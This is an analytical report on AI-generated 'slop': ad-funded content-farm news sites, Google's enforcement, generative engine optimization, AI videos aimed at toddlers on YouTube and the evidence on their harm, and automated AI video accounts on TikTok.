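Few companies would choose to advertise beside a made-up story, but programmatic advertising places their ads without them choosing each page. When someone opens a page, code on it sends a request for an ad to an automated exchange, with some information about the page and the visitor. Advertisers' software then bids for the space, and the winning ad appears in a fraction of a second. For example, an airline may have set its software to target people who recently looked at flights to Spain. If one of them opens a page containing a hoax and the airline wins the bid, its ad appears there.

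In October 2025, for example, a site called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at halftime (NewsGuard, 2026). Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. The page carried ads for brands including Expedia, AT&T, YouTube and Hotels.com. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had earlier found 141 major brands advertising on such sites within two months.

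An advertiser can refuse to bid on a list of sites, but someone has to compile the list, and advertisers pay by default. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues argue in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's running tally of these sites, that this default gives people a reason to create them at scale. The advertiser's measurements may not reveal the problem, since an impression on News 24 counts the same as one on a real newspaper's site.

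Google both sends visitors to these pages and sells ads on them. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* notes that AI content farms appear in Google News and Discover, and that Google probably often profits from their ads through AdSense. Google also has a strong reason to remove these pages, since people who keep landing on junk may switch to another search engine. But that loss would be gradual and hard to measure, whereas Google earns ad income as soon as people view the pages.

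Operators can build these sites quickly. According to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026), the ad measurement firm DoubleVerify found a network of more than 200 "made-for-advertising" sites run by a single group. The group left its AI prompts visible in the sites' code and built the sites from templates, so each additional site would have taken very little work.

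### How many sites, and how many readers

NewsGuard counted 49 AI content farms in 2023 and 3,006, in 16 languages, by March 2026. Its press release defines them as sites where AI produces a substantial portion of the content, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader is likely to assume that people wrote the articles. The tracker by Sadeghi and colleagues also requires strong evidence that nobody exercises significant oversight. That requirement matters for a company like Brown Brothers Media, which says that an editor approves everything.

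Pangram Labs' AI-text detector flags news sites that seem to have a lot of AI-generated content, and NewsGuard's analysts then review them and remove false positives. This catches operators who would have escaped simpler methods, such as searching for chatbot error messages accidentally left in articles.

It also makes the growth harder to interpret. NewsGuard says its tally more than doubled in the year to March 2026. That is an average of a little over 125 new sites a month if the tally only just doubled, whereas NewsGuard put the latest growth at 300 to 500 a month. Operators may well have sped up, but a better detector would raise the number even if they hadn't. Not all the sites are commercial. NewsGuard links 358 of them, about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that imitates local newspapers and presumably aims more to persuade than to earn advertising income.

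The number of sites is a poor measure of how many people read them. Someone can register 200 addresses in an afternoon and get no visitors, while Space Daily counts as one site and gets an estimated ten million page views a month.

DoubleVerify's data come closer to measuring traffic. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that monthly ad requests to pages of low-quality AI content rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. In the second quarter, there were more than five times as many such sites as a year earlier, but only four times as much traffic to them, so traffic per site fell by more than a fifth. The new sites seem to be attracting fewer visitors than the older ones did, or taking visitors from them.

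Even 834 million requests may represent a modest audience, because a page sends a separate request for each advertising space and some pages request new ads as the reader scrolls. At ten requests per page view, a number chosen for illustration, the September total would come from about 83 million page views, not much more than the 65 million attributed to Brown Brothers Media alone. Either the whole category is fairly small, or DoubleVerify's count leaves out much of it. The total also depends on what DoubleVerify considers low-quality.

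Graphite, a search optimization company, ran AI detectors on a random sample of 65,000 English-language articles from January 2020 to May 2025, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). It counted an article as AI-generated if the detectors attributed more than half of its content to AI. The share of AI-generated articles rose steeply after the release of ChatGPT, peaked in November 2024 and then leveled off at about half. Graphite's headline figure was 52%. It got 50% when it repeated the study in early 2026, but it had switched from two detectors to three, so the small drop may not be real.

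AI-generated articles are much less common among those that people are likely to find. Graphite found that they made up only 14% of the articles ranking in Google search. If half of all new articles are AI-generated, an AI-generated article is about a sixth as likely to rank as one written by a person. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different samples and because detectors make mistakes, especially with text that a person and an AI wrote together. It also covers only search, so it misses Google News' "For You" tab, where Brown Brothers Media did particularly well.

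Graphite's 50% figure is not limited to spam, since it counts an AI-written account of a zoning meeting the same as an AI-written hoax about the Super Bowl. Kennedy describes Nano Media, a nonprofit that uses AI to turn transcripts of local government meetings into news stories for Arlington, Massachusetts, and Bucksport, Maine. Few commercial publishers would send a reporter to every such meeting, so this is the kind of benefit Kommers and colleagues expect from cheap generation. Kennedy adds that Arlington already has a nonprofit news site with real reporters.

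All three firms sell something related to their findings. NewsGuard licenses its list of AI content farms to advertisers and DoubleVerify charges for measuring where ads appear, so both benefit if the problem looks large. Graphite's clients pay for help with search rankings, so it benefits if mass-produced AI articles look like a poor substitute. These interests are not a reason to dismiss the figures, and Graphite's finding that Google ranks few AI articles is some evidence against the more alarming interpretation of the other two firms' figures. But the fastest-growing numbers are the least closely related to readership, and nobody has published a good estimate of how many people read these sites.

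### Google's rules and how it enforced them

In March 2024, Google revised its spam policies to prohibit "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users. The rule does not ban AI writing, and it applies whether AI, people or both wrote the pages. Google's examples include using generative AI to make many pages that add no value for users, and spreading material over several sites to hide its scale. Google can rank offending sites lower or remove them from its results.

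Purpose and value are hard to judge from outside. A publisher can always claim that it wants to inform people and post guidelines saying so. Google has a separate rule against taking over an expired web address to exploit its old ranking. That rule seems to fit defunct blogs like the Hairpin better than Silicon Canals, which was still publishing when it changed owners in an ordinary sale.

When Futurism approached Google about Brown Brothers Media, Google gave a generic comment and took no lasting action that the reporters could see. Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site και τα ανέθετε* (2026), a Greek summary of Futurism's reporting, says that about two weeks after the investigation came out, the sites had vanished from Google News and were extremely hard to find in search. Searching for a site's exact name returned only its social media accounts,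 mentions on other websites and unrelated things with the same name. A publication that merely stops publishing normally still appears in searches for its name, so Google almost certainly removed these sites deliberately.

Google can therefore shut off this kind of business almost completely when it decides to. But it had been sending visitors to the network for a long time. If traffic held at 50 million page views a month from the May 2025 press release to the September 2026 investigation, the sites received about 800 million page views. Removing a site from search does not by itself refund its advertisers. Two reporters also needed several months to expose one network, while NewsGuard was adding hundreds of sites to its list every month.

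The network may not be finished. On October 19, less than three weeks after Futurism reported the halt, Silicon Canals updated its editorial policy. The policy now states that AI "may produce much of an initial draft", that a team member approves every article, and that a named byline belongs to the person who approved it. This disclosure is much more honest than inventing a NASA engineer. Even if the articles do not improve, it may also take the site outside NewsGuard's definition, which covers only sites that do not clearly disclose their use of AI.

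### Writing for chatbots

Operators who lose their place in search results can try to reach people through chatbots, which increasingly look up and cite web pages to answer questions. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing and arranging pages so that chatbots will cite or recommend them. Flynn and Fischer write that brands and publishers now compete to influence those recommendations, which has worsened the incentive problems of search optimization.

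GEO makes money differently. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer may never open the page behind it, so the page earns little from advertising, but a recommendation is valuable to whoever sells the product. A mattress company could commission AI-written lists of the best mattresses for a dozen websites, put its own near the top of each, and hope that a chatbot takes their agreement as evidence that the mattress is good. The company would then count how often chatbots mention its mattress, which doesn't measure whether customers sleep well on it.

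Reputable publishers also try to get chatbots to cite their work. Digiday reports that The Washington Post appointed its first head of SEO and AI discovery in October 2025. Wanting chatbots to cite good reporting, or Google to rank it, is not spam.

Chatbots already cite some AI-written pages. Graphite found that AI had written 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, compared with 14% of those in Google search. The gap is too small to show that chatbots are worse than Google at filtering out AI-written articles, but even a modest share could affect the quality of answers, public trust and the data used to train later models.

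DoubleVerify's figures are weak evidence for the link Flynn and Fischer's headline draws between the fivefold rise in slop sites and GEO. A page normally requests ads when it loads in a browser, not when a chatbot retrieves its text. The rise to 834 million monthly ad requests therefore suggests that most of these sites still rely on the older method of getting people, or bots that pass for people, to open their pages.

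## AI-generated videos for young children on YouTube

When an adult quickly closes a page of filler, Google gets some evidence that the page is bad. YouTube gets much less evidence when a two-year-old watches a bad video, because toddlers will stare at things that make no sense to them and an adult in another room often decides when they stop. People were already making money from these viewing habits before they had generative AI.

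### Tuning videos before generative AI

In 2017, parents and reporters drew attention to thousands of videos on YouTube and YouTube Kids, the company's app for children up to 12, that showed Elsa from *Frozen*, Peppa Pig and other familiar characters in scenes with violence, sexual themes and drug use. The scandal became known as Elsagate. Gioino (2026) writes in *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids* that the uploaders used tags such as "education" and "fun" to get past YouTube's filters.

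The writer and artist James Bridle described how such videos came about in a November 2017 essay, *Something Is Wrong on the Internet*. Uploaders strung popular search terms together in their titles, so one title might include a nursery rhyme, a surprise egg and several superheroes. They reused the same songs and animations with different characters. Bridle couldn't tell how much of the work was automated, and pointed out that even human performers ended up acting out whatever combination of keywords was popular. Some of the worst videos were probably cruel jokes. Others could be made without bad intentions, by an uploader who noticed that Elsa and injections both got views.

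That month, YouTube said it had closed more than 50 channels in a week and removed thousands of videos. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, an American group that campaigns against marketing to children, told Gioino that the company had removed 150,000 videos and several hundred channels at the time of the scandal.

Respectable producers also tuned their videos to hold children's attention. CoComelon is a cartoon about a toddler called JJ and his family, and its "Wheels on the Bus" video alone has nearly 8.5 billion views. David Segal of The New York Times described in 2022 how its producer, Moonbug Entertainment, tested episodes. Once a month, staff brought children into the London office one at a time and showed them a few episodes. For children over two, they placed a smaller screen, which they called the Distractatron, a few feet away. It played a loop of dull scenes, such as someone pouring coffee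 or getting a haircut. Staff noted each time the child looked away from the cartoon to the smaller screen.

Researchers for *Sesame Street* had done much the same in the late 1960s, with a slide projector as the distraction, but they also checked whether children learned anything. David Lowenstein, a former executive at PBS Kids, the American public broadcaster's children's service, described this approach in Brookings' *Behind the Screen* (2026), a panel discussion on AI slop and young children. The producers set learning goals before anyone wrote a script, tested unfinished episodes on children, and changed whatever confused them, bored them or failed to teach the intended lesson.

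The second check matters because a child who looks away may be bored or may be thinking about what just happened, and the Distractatron records both the same way. An editor who cuts every such moment will make a video that is hard to stop watching, but may also cut the pauses in which a child would have worked something out.

### What generation changed

Moonbug could test only a few episodes a month, and each one took animators a long time to make. *5 Kinds of "Educational" AI Slop to Watch Out For*, by Carla Engelbrecht, describes a channel without that constraint, JoJoFunland, which started on August 5, 2025, and had 7,770 videos by January 20, 2026. Engelbrecht has worked in children's media for 25 years, at Netflix, *Sesame Street* and PBS Kids, and uses AI to make educational videos herself.

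JoJoFunland averaged 46 videos a day, or one every 31 minutes. At that rate, it would have taken five weeks to pass CoComelon's channel, which dates from 2006 and has about 1,600 videos. Engelbrecht describes the videos on channels like JoJoFunland as colorful and generally nonsensical. With almost no searching, she found three more such channels, all started in August 2025, with between 3,463 and 7,860 videos each.

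Nobody has published JoJoFunland's exact production process, but the usual steps are simple. A creator describes a scene, has a model draw and animate it, adds a song, and writes a title containing words like "toddler" and "ABC". According to Engelbrecht, AI can also make the thumbnails, and operators can automate the posting. For the New York Times investigation *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, Lajka interviewed Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Sargodha, Pakistan. Hassan taught herself to make animated animal videos and sing-along songs with the AI tools Whisk, from Google, and Runway, and now does this full-time.

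Many operators seem to post videos without checking them. She found an alphabet video from another channel in which the lettering on a beautifully rendered train is a jumble of shapes that only resemble letters. Image and video models often make this mistake, and anyone who watched the clip before posting it would probably have noticed. If JoJoFunland's videos last 30 seconds each, a person could watch a full day's output in 23 minutes.

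JoJoFunland probably earned very little. Its 7,770 videos had 3.1 million views in total, or about 400 each. At the hypothetical rate of $1 per 1,000 views, the average video would earn 40 cents and the whole channel about $3,100. It may not have earned even that, since it was far below YouTube's payment threshold for Shorts. Longer videos with the same number of views would qualify more easily, because they would need an average of only about nine seconds of watch time per view to reach even the 8,000 hours that YouTube will require from 2027.

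Creators keep making these videos because one might become a hit. Engelbrecht describes a video called "Baby Anna and Dinosaur at the Window", in which dinosaurs dressed as the Joker and Captain America chase a baby to the tune of a lullaby. It got nearly 21 million views in two weeks, almost seven times as many as all of JoJoFunland's videos combined. Online tutorials openly teach this strategy. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan who studies children's use of media, told the Brookings panel about YouTubers who advise beginners to make many such videos, telling them that something will trend.

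Moonbug's staff had to find out which scenes kept a child's attention before they paid for an episode. An operator who uploads 46 new videos a day can use YouTube's recommender to find this out, then copy whatever does well, without knowing anything about children. As with the Facebook images, people select what to copy.

### How much of it children see

The best-known figure comes from one session in Lajka's investigation for the Times, in which more than 40% of the videos recommended after "Wheels on the Bus" appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. The investigation reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. Over several weeks, reporters played videos from popular channels such as CoComelon, *Bluey* and Ms. Rachel in a private browser, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. They looked for YouTube's AI labels and for visual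 errors, and used an AI detector as a further check.

That figure comes from a single 15-minute session of Shorts, perhaps 30 to 60 videos, and the article doesn't give the share for the other sessions. A private browser also has no viewing history, so its recommendations may be quite different from those on an account that a family has used for years. Fairplay's *YouTube* (2026), a press release for an open letter to the company, omits these qualifications and states that 40% of the videos recommended after popular preschool shows contained AI-generated content.

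Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, published the other widely quoted numbers in its *AI Slop Report*. Its staff looked through the top 100 trending channels in every country in October 2025 and picked out the AI slop channels by hand. They defined slop as careless, low-quality content generated with automatic tools and distributed to farm views and subscriptions or to sway political opinion. According to The Daily Dot's *Make it stop*, they found 278 such channels among 15,000 (a little under 2%), and together these had 63 billion views and estimated revenue of $117 million a year.

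Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and went through the first 500 Shorts. The first 16 contained no slop, but 104 of the 500 (21%) were AI-generated. Staff classified 165 (33%) as "brainrot", their term for compulsive, nonsensical video that is often, but not always, made with AI. The Daily Dot's headline gave the 21% figure as 20% of all YouTube videos, although Kapwing had tested only one account, on one occasion, and it wasn't a child's.

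Neither part of the study was about children. The most-viewed channel on Kapwing's list, Bandar Apna Dost, shows a realistic monkey in comic and touching human situations. Children surely watch it, but other people may too. Kapwing estimated the channel's annual earnings at $4.25 million by applying an average rate to its views, without knowing whether the channel earned money from them. The letter to YouTube gives the same figure for the annual earnings of the top AI slop channels "targeting kids." The match suggests that the figure comes from Kapwing. If so, it is a rough estimate for one channel that Kapwing never said was for children.

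*Slop for Kids* (Goes Mintz and Bozzi, 2026), a study from the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, reports a less alarming result, that few of the AI-generated children's videos it examined reached high view counts. The researchers collected English and Portuguese videos from 2022 to 2024 that referred to both "AI" and "children", then picked out the AI-generated children's videos by hand. These were mainly songs and stories, and their number grew over the period. The search would have missed videos that didn't mention AI, and the data stops before 2025, when video generators improved a great deal. Still, JoJoFunland's 400 views per video a year later is consistent with the low view counts in the study.

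A child's feed could still be full of AI videos. Goes Mintz and Bozzi sampled uploads, while Lajka sampled YouTube's recommendations, and a recommender promotes videos that are already doing well. Suppose 100 generated videos get 400 views each and one gets 21 million. Nearly all of them have failed, but a child who sees one is almost certainly seeing the hit. The number of uploads is therefore a poor measure of children's exposure, and JoJoFunland's enormous catalog probably matters less to children than the dinosaurs at the window do.

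Radesky's lab has a better method for measuring exposure. It asks parents of toddlers to copy the links of YouTube videos their children have watched, then rates those videos for quality. Radesky told the Brookings panel that AI videos had started appearing in these histories, but did not say what share they made up. Until someone publishes that figure, the evidence supports the claim that young children can easily come across AI videos on YouTube, but not any particular percentage.

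### Why a toddler's watch time is a poor measure

People of any age keep watching things they get nothing from, and toddlers are especially prone to this. Radesky told the Brookings panel that infants look straight at a new object, which is useful because they need to take it in before moving on. Young children have little control over this response, so a video that keeps introducing new objects can hold their gaze without a story. She called this a shallow sort of engagement. In one of her examples, an ice cream cone turns into a baby animal, the parents appear, the mother is pregnant, and then something explodes and covers everything in ice cream.

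There is direct evidence that very young children will look at a video whether or not it makes sense. Pempek, Kirkorian and colleagues (2010), in *Video Comprehensibility and Attention in Very Young Children*, showed children between six months and two years old normal segments of *Teletubbies* and segments with shuffled shots or reversed speech. Children of 18 and 24 months looked longer at the normal version, but those of 6 and 12 months did not. For one-year-olds, watch time may therefore not distinguish a coherent video from a scrambled one. The older children's preference is mildly reassuring, but the study did not test whether they would also prefer a coherent program to a more sensational video.

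YouTube uses satisfaction surveys to correct what it infers from adults' watch time, but two-year-olds can't fill them in, and YouTube turns off comments on videos that it classes as "made for kids". In TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026), Matt Halprin, YouTube's vice president of trust and safety, defended its policy on manipulative videos by saying that viewers find them off-putting and don't want to come back. Adults give YouTube useful feedback by not returning, but a toddler who is confused by a video may well watch it again.

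Adults also decide when much of a toddler's viewing begins and ends. Lajka spoke to Allison Sims, a mother in Texas who often put on YouTube for her two-year-old while making dinner. If dinner takes 20 minutes to make, the session lasts 20 minutes, however good the videos are. Sims's daughter learned to scroll through Shorts by herself, which gives the recommender more information because a swipe shows that she wanted to see something else. But her scrolling mainly shows which clips, perhaps those with the most explosions, held her attention longest.

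Parents can misjudge what a child gets from a video, so they are an imperfect substitute for a survey. In *Do Babies Learn From Baby Media?*, DeLoache, Chiong and colleagues (2010) had children of 12 to 18 months watch a popular vocabulary DVD at home several times a week for four weeks. These children learned no more of its words than children who never saw it. Parents who liked the DVD tended to overestimate how much their child had learned. Videos with titles that promise to teach the alphabet presumably benefit from the same tendency.

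Selection by engagement is therefore poorly suited to a toddler audience. In the earlier numerical example, picking the item with the highest metric did harm when attention-grabbing power varied more than value did and the two were negatively correlated. Both conditions are plausible here. Ellen Doherty, whose company produces *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*, told Lajka that the show controls its pace so that a young child can follow it. In a story about brushing teeth, for example, Daniel takes long pauses. Similar pauses in a short clip would give viewers several chances to swipe away.

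### What is known about harm

Some of the videos show unsafe behavior. Engelbrecht found an alphabet video in which a photorealistic "Teacher Shan" eats a raw elderberry for the letter E. Elderberries are poisonous unless cooked. Another alphabet video illustrates J for jelly with a woman using her teeth to pull a banknote out of a block of jelly that has coins embedded in it. Engelbrecht found the same clip in several other videos, so the problem seems to be that somebody added unsuitable stock footage, not that a model generated the scene.

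Other videos teach incorrect information. Besides the train video with invented letters, Engelbrecht found a mathematics video with 202,000 views that she describes as full of visual errors and misleading lessons. In another video, a baby eats an apple and something red oozes from its mouth.

Anyone can watch the videos and see these hazards, but how often a child has copied one is unknown, and neither Engelbrecht nor Lajka reports a case. The jelly video had only 790 views. She found her examples by searching for phrases like "ABC learning for kids" and watching whatever slop appeared, after which YouTube recommended more of it. They therefore don't represent an average child's viewing, though a tired parent might easily make the same kind of search.

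Experiments on how video affects young children's attention are older than AI video. In *The Immediate Impact of Different Types of Television on Young Children's Executive Function*, Lillard and Peterson (2011) assigned 60 four-year-olds to nine minutes of a fast, fantastical cartoon, a slower educational cartoon, or drawing. They then tested the children's executive function, the skills people use to control their attention and behavior. In one task, a child had to touch their toes when told to touch their head. The children who had watched the fast cartoon did worse than the others.

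That cartoon was both fast and fantastical, so either feature could have been responsible. Lillard, Drell and colleagues (2015) tested the two features separately in *Further Examination of the Immediate Impact of Television on Children's Executive Function*. In an experiment with 80 children, only fantastical shows lowered executive function scores, whether the shows were fast or slow. In another experiment, with 60 four-year-olds, a fast, fantastical show lowered scores even though it was educational.

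One of the videos Lajka describes is very fantastical: a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. If these findings carry over, AI videos should temporarily impair children's self-control too. But many ordinary cartoons should have the same effect, since those are what the researchers used. They tested children immediately after a show, so it is unclear from the results whether the effect lasts an afternoon or builds up over months. The children were also four or older, whereas many of the AI videos are for toddlers.

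Fantasy is not always bad for learning. In *Shovels and Swords*, Weisberg, Ilgaz and colleagues (2015) taught 154 preschoolers new words with storybooks and toys about either realistic subjects, such as farms, or fantastical ones, such as dragons. Both groups understood the words equally well afterward, but the fantasy group got better at producing them. Adults were reading and playing with these children, and the stories made sense. Random transformations that nobody explains are a different experience, so the egg-hatching horse may be a problem more because nothing follows from it than because it is impossible.

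Radesky told the Brookings panel that high-quality educational media is correlated with better language skills, and low-quality media with more behavioral and sleep problems. She has also found that young children in lower-income families, and in families without good child care, are more likely to watch YouTube regularly and for longer. Those circumstances could themselves affect a child's sleep and behavior, so it is hard to say how much the videos contribute.

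Experts have other worries that nobody seems to have tested on AI video. In one popular genre of clips, realistic animals dive into swimming pools. Rachel Barr, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, told Lajka that a young child has to work hard to reconcile a real-looking giraffe with a real-looking pool, and learns nothing about either. Her colleague McCall Booth suggested that children who grow up with realistic but improbable scenes may later find it harder to recognize fakes. They could also mistake real things for fakes. Radesky said at Brookings that her 16-year-old son calls things AI slop simply because he finds them unbelievable.

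Without waiting for experiments, the American Academy of Pediatrics has advised parents to avoid AI-generated and highly sensationalized content for young children, and cautioned against short-form video. This is sensible advice, since parents lose nothing by choosing a show like *Daniel Tiger* instead. It is weaker as evidence for the claim in the letter to YouTube that AI slop "harms children's development". The claim is worded as fact, but the research so far makes it only plausible.

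The size of any harm also depends on what a child would otherwise have watched. Franz told Gioino that only about 5% of YouTube videos for children under eight are high-quality. If so, most AI videos replace other poor videos, such as people unwrapping toys, and the difference to the child may be small. Hassan made a similar point when Lajka asked about distracting effects, answering that television and other YouTube channels rely heavily on visual effects and that she was following an established model. Radesky worries that the volume of AI videos crowds good programs out of the feed, so that their makers lose views and children stop encountering them. That may be the most serious long-run effect of cheaply made videos, but nobody has measured it.

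### The letter to YouTube

On April 1, 2026, 135 organizations and 102 individual experts sent an open letter to Neal Mohan, the head of YouTube, and Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, which owns it. Fairplay organized it, and the signatories included Radesky, the American Federation of Teachers and Jonathan Haidt, the author of *The Anxious Generation*. It followed a verdict in Los Angeles the week before, in which, according to The Star's *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from 'AI slop' videos* (2026), a jury found that YouTube had designed its platform to hook young users without concern for their well-being. The letter made six demands:

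- label all AI-generated content on YouTube clearly
- bar it from YouTube Kids
- prohibit it in "made for kids" videos on the main platform
- stop recommending it to anyone under 18
- give parents a control that turns it off, even in searches
- stop investing in AI-generated videos for children

The last demand refers to Google's investment of $1 million in Animaj, a studio that uses AI to make children's videos.

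YouTube's spokesperson, Boot Bullwinkle, told Gioino that YouTube Kids limits AI-generated content to "a small set of high-quality channels", that parents can block channels, and that the company was developing AI labels for the app. In January, YouTube's *A decade of building for teens and families* (2026) had called YouTube Kids a "walled garden" with a curated library. Lajka nevertheless easily found the pool-diving type of video there, and YouTube removed three realistic AI videos from the app after the Times pointed them out.

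The main disagreement is whether to judge a video by the tool used to make it or by its quality. A ban on AI would be simpler to state and would not require YouTube to decide what is good for a three-year-old. But it would exclude Engelbrecht's own videos, and possibly uses that Lowenstein hopes for, such as versions of good programs in dozens of languages. Goes Mintz and Bozzi found that many children's videos lie somewhere on a spectrum of AI use, so YouTube would also have to define which videos the ban covers, including whether it applies to a human-written song with a generated background.

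Judging quality avoids those problems but takes far more work, and YouTube receives more than 20 million videos a day. As a compromise, Engelbrecht proposes that when a channel uploads faster than a human team could, YouTube withhold its advertising revenue until a person has reviewed it. This seems the most practical proposal, because YouTube already knows how many videos each channel uploads, and few honest producers of toddler videos make 46 a day. Operators could spread their uploads over many channels, but each new channel would have to reach YouTube's payment thresholds separately.

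### YouTube's rules and how it applies them

YouTube's rules already describe most of these videos. When YouTube decides who gets paid, it applies special quality principles to "made for kids" content. These principles count against videos that are deceptively educational, put familiar characters in inappropriate situations, or are hard to follow, which the company says is often the result of "mass production or autogeneration". An offending video can lose some or all of its advertising income, and a channel that focuses on such material can be removed from the YouTube Partner Program, through which creators earn money.

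A broader YouTube policy covers all channels. In July 2025, YouTube renamed it from "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content" and clarified that it included mass-produced videos. YouTube reworded the policy again on July 16, 2026. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) lists the three categories that cannot earn money: generic or repetitive videos, "unsatisfying or off-putting" ones, and AI characters who pose as human experts on subjects such as health or finance. YouTube's examples include characters who repeatedly meet the same situation with the same outcome, unrelated AI clips stitched together to shock viewers, and a series about animals in exaggerated distress. According to Tubefilter, the rewording did not change the rules, though some coverage called it a tightening.

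In March 2026, YouTube also changed its advertising guidelines to deny ad revenue to shocking videos that show young-looking characters, human or not, in distress and feature things like body parts or gore. This rule would cover many of the Elsagate videos.

These rules mostly govern payment, so a channel that breaks them can stay online and YouTube can keep recommending it. They also deter only people who earn money from their videos or expect to. The operator of a channel with 400 views per video may be motivated more by the hope of a hit than by current income, and the rules will deter them only if they believe YouTube will enforce them when a hit comes. YouTube says that its reviewers can't check every video and may concentrate on certain ones, such as a channel's newest and most-viewed. That is reasonable, since children are likely to see those videos, but it allows a channel to post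 thousands of others that neither its operator nor a YouTube reviewer has watched.

Many of the known penalties followed questions from reporters. Lajka sent YouTube five channels as examples, and the company suspended all five from the Partner Program and blocked them from YouTube Kids. It also removed a video, similar to those from 2017, in which someone chases animals that change color when injected with a syringe. Similar videos stayed up on the same channel. YouTube terminated seven channels after Sullivan (2026) reported on more such videos in *AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding Children’s Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed*. Franz complained to Gioino that the company acts on channels that get press coverage but does not address the overall problem.

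YouTube has also acted on a larger scale, though not specifically for children. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that the company terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and was testing surveys that let viewers flag slop. Human creators who never show their faces complained that the crackdown was hurting them. Stricter enforcement could also wrongly penalize people who make children's media, where animators and puppeteers work out of view.

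### Labels that miss animation

YouTube requires creators to disclose AI in videos that a viewer could mistake for reality, but Lajka reports that it does not require this for animated children's videos. In May 2026, YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced more visible labels and software that adds them when a creator has not disclosed significant photorealistic AI use. The label now appears below a long video or on top of a Short. For animated or obviously unreal content, any disclosure is in the expanded description, which viewers must open. The automatic labels do not apply on YouTube Kids, according to the headline of projuktizonebd's *AI content to be automatically labeled on YouTube* (2026), a repost of a Mashable article.

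The rule makes sense as a way to prevent deception, since no adult will mistake a cartoon elephant for a real one. But parents also want to know whether a video was made with AI because nobody may have checked it. Fairplay's *Statement on YouTube’s Pledge to Clearly Label AI Videos* objects that the new labels miss the animated videos that fill children's feeds, and that disclosures don't work on children anyway. Toddlers can't read them, so a prominent label on animation would help mainly when a parent is in the room.

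YouTube says that a disclosure label alone does not change how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money. A label that software could detect would be more useful, because parents could then filter out every video that carried it.

YouTube has commercial reasons to be careful about restricting AI content. In his annual letter, Mohan named managing AI slop as a priority for 2026, but he also reported that more than a million channels a day had used YouTube's AI creation tools in December (YouTube, 2026). A switch that hid all AI content would hide those channels' work too. Videos for children also earn less than others, including for content farms, because American privacy law keeps YouTube from using children's personal data to target ads at them, as Franz explained to the Brookings panel.

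In August 2026 YouTube announced another change to how it counts views. *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* (Mendez, 2026) reports that creators expected the change to bring a deluge of AI-generated videos. As of mid-November, YouTube still had no plan to block AI content. *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) suggests paying for YouTube Premium to avoid AI-generated advertisements, or limiting time on Shorts. Parents have been able to set such a limit for their children since early 2026. This is probably the most effective step they can take, since Lajka found most of these videos on Shorts, though it also reduces the time a child spends on good videos.

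## Automated AI accounts on TikTok

JoJoFunland's operator posted 46 videos a day on YouTube and got about 400 views for each. Bulk posting like this makes sense only if the occasional hit makes up for the failures, and one channel can't show how often that happens. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) give a better idea in a study of TikTok for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates large platforms' algorithms. They followed several hundred accounts that posted almost nothing but AI-generated videos. They call these agentic AI accounts, meaning accounts that automate making and testing AI-generated posts with little human work.

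### Finding and counting the accounts

TikTok opens on the For You feed, which recommends videos from both popular accounts and accounts with hardly any followers. The researchers created a new account in Italy and trained its feed to show AI videos, starting by watching a few dozen from accounts they already knew. They then scrolled the feed in three two-hour sessions between July 1 and August 4, 2025. If a video looked AI-generated, they watched it to the end, and if not, they skipped it within five seconds. Afterward, they downloaded the viewing history and listed the accounts behind the AI videos.

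The list had 383 accounts. The researchers monitored 354 of them daily from August 13 to September 13, 2025, because the rest had disappeared, changed their names or did not load reliably. Those 354 accounts had 43,798 posts and more than 4.5 billion views.

The 4.5 billion views are almost certainly a running total since the accounts began. Some summaries, including OECD's *AI-Generated Harmful Content Spreads Widely on TikTok* (2025), place them all within one month. The mistake is understandable, since the study's executive summary dates all 43,798 posts to the monitoring period, but the results section gives only 9,898 posts for that period. The views cannot plausibly all date from it either. The ten most-viewed accounts got about 346 million views during the month, and the tenth got 14.2 million. To reach 4.5 billion, the other 344 accounts would have needed an average of 12.1 million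 each, nearly as many as the tenth account, although more than a third of all the accounts posted nothing new.

The researchers acknowledge that their sample does not represent TikTok as a whole, or even its AI accounts. TikTok's feed adapts quickly, so watching one video from a trend to the end brings more of the same. Their feed drifted toward sexualized images of women, which probably inflated the number of such accounts in the sample. The sample also includes many Italian accounts because the researchers worked from Italy. Successful accounts are overrepresented too, because a feed shows only videos that TikTok is recommending to somebody, and an operator whose posts reached nobody had little chance of being included. Bulk posting therefore probably works less well in general than it did for these accounts.

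### How automated they are

"Agentic" suggests software that runs an account by itself. The researchers had no access to the operators or their tools, and inferred automation mainly from steady posting of nearly identical clips. For a few accounts, the inference is strong. One posted 70 videos in a single day, and another, veritaswebb, posted 374 in the month. But only 205 accounts posted anything new, and only 61 of those averaged more than one post a day. A person with a phone and a video generator could easily match the posting rate of most of these accounts.

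AI Forensics had introduced the term a few months earlier. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that could research trends, write and schedule posts, and adjust them to what the audience likes, all from a single prompt. Software would then be choosing what to make, but the report presents this as a possibility, not as something the researchers observed. For most of the monitored accounts, it is safer to assume that software made the videos while a person looked at the view counts and chose what to make next, as on Facebook.

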